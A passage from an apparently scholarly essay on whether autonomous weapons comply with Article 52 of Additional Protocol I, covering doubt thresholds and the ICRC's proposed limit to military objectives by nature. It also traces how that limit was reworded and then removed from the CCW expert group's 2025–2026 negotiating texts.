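Sari argues that the law concerns the individual object, relying partly on judgments of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In the Strugar case, over the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, the judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target, found none, and did not accept a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. In the Dragomir Milošević case, the appeal judges refused to assess attacks by the character of the zone where they took place. Sari also cites Agnieszka Jachec-Neale's book on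 military objectives, which quotes the view that Article 52(2) stops commanders "from relying exclusively on abstract categorisations".

These authorities clearly rule out treating everything in a place as a target. They are less clear about an order to strike only the tanks there, because each object must then pass a test before the weapon hits it. The word "exclusively" also does not rule out using a category together with a check on each object.

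Wood imagines an enemy command centre in a city with five to ten civilian workers inside. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. An armed autonomous drone would kill the soldiers and three to five of the civilians, whose mops it would mistake for rifles. Wood argues that the drone, like the bomb, is directed at a specific military objective, the command centre, and that it cannot separately attack a cleaner because only people attack, while a machine merely executes a process.

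Whether Wood's argument works depends on how one counts attacks. The ICRC counts a separate attack each time a weapon selects and engages a person or object, so a shot at a cleaner would be an attack on a civilian. Wood counts one attack, on the building. In a 2024 book that Sari cites, Kwik traces much of the disagreement about autonomous weapons to what an attack includes. However attacks are counted, Wood's example begins with a building that someone has already chosen, so it does little to show that unknown vehicles scattered across a valley are a specific objective.

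The most convincing reading is that identifying a class of target, such as tanks, is enough to launch the weapon but not to justify a strike. The treaty refers to "a" specific objective, and the distinction between a tank and a tractor matters only when the weapon encounters one or the other. On this reading, a commander may send the weapon into a valley, but something has to confirm that each object is a tank before the weapon strikes it.

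### Putting a number on doubt

That confirmation will never be certain, so Article 52(3)'s presumption for cases of doubt matters. Damian Copeland, whose 2025 book on legal reviews of autonomous weapons Sari discusses, argues that words such as "doubt" presuppose distinctly human cognition. A state could therefore insist, as a matter of law, that humans perform or directly control the tasks these rules govern.

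Sari replies that the presumption sets out what attackers must do when their information falls short, but does not specify who must notice the shortfall. On this view, a weapon that holds fire whenever its confidence score drops below a set level complies with the rule. This is largely persuasive, but a confidence score reflects fewer reasons for doubt than a person can consider. An officer may hesitate because of a rumour that the enemy has put out decoys, while the software will give a good decoy a high score unless someone has designed it to account for decoys.

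The weapon also needs a numerical threshold for doubt, and states disagree on how much doubt is too much. The table lists the standards Sari collects, some of which come from passages about people rather than objects. The last column applies each standard to a hypothetical case in which a system correctly estimates a 70% chance that an object is a military objective.

| Source of the standard | Standard | Result at 70% |
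|---|---|---|
| Red Cross commentary of 1987 | Even slight doubt calls for more information | Hold fire |
| United Kingdom | Only "substantial doubt" protects the target | Unclear |
| Norway | More likely than not to be a lawful target | May strike |
| France and Spain | "Reasonable certainty" | Probably hold fire |
| United States | Honest, good-faith belief, not "mere speculation" | Unclear |

Only Norway's standard converts directly into a number, which is any confidence above 50%. If the estimates are accurate, nearly half of the strikes made at 51% confidence will hit something that is not a military objective. That threshold looks more alarming in software than in a manual, because someone who programs a weapon for hundreds of encounters has to consider the error rate, while a commander making one hard decision may never have to.

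Schmitt and Thurnher propose that the weapon hold fire whenever a reasonable attacker with the same information would do so. They accept that measuring doubt in this way will be very difficult. The threshold of doubt could be fixed, in which case commanders should use the weapon only where that threshold is reasonable. Alternatively, people could adjust it before launch and perhaps during the mission, for example after reports that displaced civilians had entered the area. Schmitt and Thurnher would tolerate more doubt in heavy fighting than in a quiet sector.

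Sari likewise thinks the search for one fixed threshold is misconceived, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and on the danger of a mistake. A simple formula, which is an illustration and not a legal test, shows what this would involve. Let p be the probability that the object is a military objective, A the value of destroying it if it is one, and H the harm of hitting it if it is civilian. The expected gain exceeds the expected harm when

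p > H / (A + H)

The weapon needs 90% confidence if a mistake would be nine times as bad as a success would be good, but only 50% if the two are equal.

A sliding threshold therefore requires someone to estimate A and H, which again requires the contextual judgement about military advantage that a confidence score seemed to avoid. It is also hard to reconcile with Article 52(3), which does not say that attackers may accept more doubt when the target would be more valuable.

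## The proposal to limit autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature

States could avoid much of the difficulty with buses and trucks by prohibiting the use of autonomous weapons to select them as targets. The ICRC has called for binding rules on these weapons since 2021. It wants a new treaty to require that they be designed and used to target only objects that are military objectives by nature.

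The ICRC argues first that the military contribution of military objectives by nature varies less. A warship in service helps the enemy on most days of a war, so a user's judgement at activation will probably still hold when the weapon strikes. The ICRC also considers these objects easier to tell from civilian ones, and contrasts a submarine's signature with the shape of a utility truck. Finally, it points out that armed forces already use autonomous weapons mostly against such objects, typically missiles and other projectiles, radars and warships.

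Present practice supports the proposed limit less than it appears to. Most of the weapons now in use operate where there are no civilians, many are fixed in place, and almost all have an operator who can intervene. Their record therefore can't show how safe a weapon would be if it searched for and attacked tanks in a busy district without an operator. Present practice does suggest that the limit would restrict armies little at the moment, although the ICRC sees them broadening the range of targets.

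The ICRC does not present the limit as sufficient. It would combine it with human supervision, limits on how long a weapon operates, over what area and how often it may strike, and a requirement to keep these weapons away from civilians and civilian objects. In one of its examples, a commander sends a weapon after a type of troop carrier when civilian vehicles nearby could foreseeably trigger it. The attack is indiscriminate even though the troop carrier is military by nature.

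### Four hard cases

Correctly recognising a tank does not establish that destroying it would bring a military advantage, as the second part of the Article 52(2) test requires. Destroying a tank that its crew abandoned yesterday still brings an advantage if the enemy can tow it away and repair it, but destroying one that was decommissioned years ago and stands on a plinth outside a town hall brings none. (The monument arguably fails the first part of the test as well, because it has lost its military character.) Designers could make the weapon check for engine heat or movement too, but this would spare every working tank parked with a cold engine as well as the monument.

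An autonomous weapon may mistake an inflatable decoy for a real tank. Article 37 of the Protocol lists decoys among the ruses that armies may lawfully use, so users have to anticipate them. A strike on a decoy in an empty field mostly wastes a munition, but a strike near houses is more serious because the user accepted a risk to civilians to destroy a tank that was not there. If a valley holds 10 tanks and 30 decoys that the weapon cannot tell apart, on average three in four of its strikes will hit decoys. A user who knows this must assume much less military advantage from each strike when judging proportionality. The ICRC accordingly expects users to understand how a weapon reacts to deception.

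An armoured personnel carrier taking wounded soldiers to hospital may be protected as a medical transport, which the Protocol defines as a military or civilian vehicle assigned exclusively to medical transport, whether permanently or temporarily. A carrier that the army assigns only to ambulance duty for the day is therefore protected, although it looks the same as before. If it brings back two wounded men along with a load of ammunition, it remains a military objective. Attackers may not target the wounded men themselves, but lawyers disagree about whether to count them in the proportionality assessment, since that rule mentions only civilians. A weapon that registers only shape and heat will not detect a red cross on the roof, and limiting it to military objectives by nature does not solve that problem.

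In the last case, lawyers disagree about whether an object belongs in the class. Dinstein's list, unlike the ICRC's, includes arms factories, main railway lines and many bridges. A state that shared Dinstein's view could accept the limit and still let a weapon search for bridges. A pickup truck with a heavy machine gun bolted to its bed is also hard to classify. The factory made it for civilians, so it could be a military objective by use, or the gun could have changed its nature. In such cases the sensor may work perfectly and the strike may bring an obvious advantage, but the first part of the test is unclear because the treaty never defines "nature". Negotiators could deal with this by adding a list of permitted targets, though it would be easier to agree on warships than on pickup trucks.

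### The case against the limit

The limit goes beyond existing law, and the ICRC describes its proposed rules as additional to the present ones. Only those who think the present rules are enough would object on that ground. The ICRC replies that states have often restricted weapons that the general rules did not absolutely prohibit. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, for example, exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition is designed to detect and engage a single object. This is a fair precedent for regulating a weapon by what it is built to hit, but a less exact one for separating military objectives by nature from those that become so by use, because the convention's sensor requirements do not draw that distinction.

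The proposal would also prevent an army from using autonomous weapons against some lawful targets. Even if the army knew that only requisitioned trucks were using a closed road, it could not send an autonomous weapon to find them. It could still attack the trucks with weapons that people aim at each one. The restriction would matter most where jamming cuts the link to a human operator, or where there are more trucks than operators.

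The limit might also give armies a reason to move soldiers in civilian vehicles, which autonomous weapons would not be allowed to attack. Wood notes that Russia and Ukraine already use civilian vehicles for assaults and supply. If the practice grew, civilian drivers would be in more danger from every kind of weapon.

Critics' best argument is that the limit would apply however good the technology became. Suppose a weapon could follow a bus, confirm that soldiers had boarded it and hold fire when unsure, and realistic trials showed that it made fewer mistakes than aircrews. The limit would still forbid its use against the bus. Sari, who would allow people to delegate target verification to a system that did it well enough, would have reason to regard this ban as a loss for civilians as well as for armies.

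The ICRC thinks the limit would be most effective if states agreed on it before anyone developed autonomous weapons for other targets. A fixed rule would be easier to verify than a standard of "reliable enough". Outsiders can often tell whether a weapon hit a tank or a bus, but they can rarely check an army's secret test results, so the looser standard would leave each army to assess its own weapons. This justifies a temporary limit better than a permanent one. A treaty could require states to review the limit after some years, so they could correct it if they had misjudged the technology.

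### How the clause changed and disappeared

The limit was in the rolling text for at least part of the negotiations in the Group of Governmental Experts. In *Key comments on the current CCW GGE 'rolling text' on autonomous weapons*, the non-profit Article 36 took the clause in the November 2024 draft as an attempt to deal with weapons that target people, and asked for fuller treatment of them. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025) welcomed the clause for the same reason at the March 2025 session and urged states to write explicit rules on such weapons. Both were interested in the clause's implication that a weapon confined to certain objects may not select a person.

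The clause had changed by 18 December 2025, the date of the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS).

| Date | Place in the text | Limit on targets |
|---|---|---|
| 26 November 2024 | Box III, 6C(iv) | Objects that are military objectives by nature, according to Article 36 |
| 12 May 2025 | Box III, 6D(iv) | Military objectives by nature, according to the ICRC |
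| 18 December 2025 | Box III, 7E | "military objects" |
| 7 July 2026 (draft report) | None | The limit is gone |
| August 2026 (ICRC proposal) | 36(b) bis | Military objectives by nature |

The Protocol does not define "military objects". If the term means military objectives, the clause adds nothing, since the law already forbids attacks on any other object. A weapon could still select a bus full of soldiers. If the term means objects of a military character, the clause comes close to what the ICRC wants. This second reading fits a little better with the clause's stated aim of minimising the likelihood of harm to civilians, because repeating existing law would not reduce that likelihood. But the November 2024 draft had a precise phrase for objects of a military character, and the December text did not use it. The clause was also only a recommendation, one of several measures that states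 "should" take.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) nevertheless cites both the December and May texts as examples of the restriction to military objectives by nature. This overstates how well the December text fits that description, so the citation is not firm evidence of the exact words used in May.

The change of wording may have been a concession. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (2026), the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told observers in January that he had limited his changes to key topics on which states had diverged. The change could equally have been loose editing.

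The limit disappeared soon afterwards. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the group's final session, quotes in den Bosch as saying that the July draft report carried over the rolling text of 5 June. The limit must therefore have been removed by 5 June, almost three months before that session opened.

In August the ICRC asked states to restore the limit in a new paragraph, 36(b) bis. It proposed a separate paragraph to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, so the restored limit would no longer have to serve that purpose too. The ICRC said the loss of the limit and the lack of any ban on targeting people significantly undermined the draft, but it still called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

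### What states argued

No public statement identifies the states that wanted the clause removed. This may be partly because the group held some of its consultations behind closed doors, as Varella (2026) reports of the March 2026 session in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. The open debate at that session was about the broader question of whether the text should go beyond existing law. Some delegations opposed concepts that existing treaties do not contain, particularly human control. The United States proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Pakistan replied that states should ask whether a safeguard addresses present-day problems, whatever words the older treaties use. Belgium warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree".

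The same disagreement continued in the final session, from 31 August to 4 September. On 2 September, according to the United Nations transcript, the United States said that several paragraphs misstated the law or exceeded the group's mandate. It opposed a new prohibition on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, because it said existing prohibitions already covered them. Russia wanted to delete paragraphs including one on national investigations. A clause that openly added to the law was unlikely to win agreement in such a debate. However, these objections concerned other paragraphs and came after the limit had been removed, so they do not show that either state was responsible for its removal.

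The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. In den Bosch presented it the following week to a preparatory meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He listed its contents as a working definition of these weapons, a statement that international humanitarian law applies to them, prohibitions, a requirement of control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on accountability. He did not mention a limit to military objectives by nature then or when he went through the revised draft on 3 September, so the adopted report very probably leaves it out.

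Before the group adopted the report, in den Bosch recorded that the exception for a specific group of targets applies only to a group that the attackers have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. The definition still covers a weapon that receives only a category of target and selects which objects within it to strike. A weapon programmed to find tanks would therefore still count as autonomous even if states restored the limit.

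Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the report creates no new legal obligations. At the preparatory meeting, Russia said it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions, and that states should choose their own forms of human control. The United States wanted the group to work out in more detail how existing rules apply. On the other side, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Switzerland and Panama regretted the loss of elements they considered important. None of these last three states mentioned the limit on targets. It had already been deleted by June, so the last-minute changes in September cannot explain its removal.

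The report asked the Seventh Review Conference, the next five-yearly meeting of the convention's parties, to endorse its contents and decide by consensus how the group should continue. Austria, Switzerland and South Africa wanted a mandate to negotiate. India preferred more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatising new technologies. The United States said the work would almost certainly need a mandate of several years.

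The November 2026 conference gave the experts two more years but did not decide whether any text they produce will be legally binding. So the ICRC's limit may not be binding even if the ICRC gets it back into the text.
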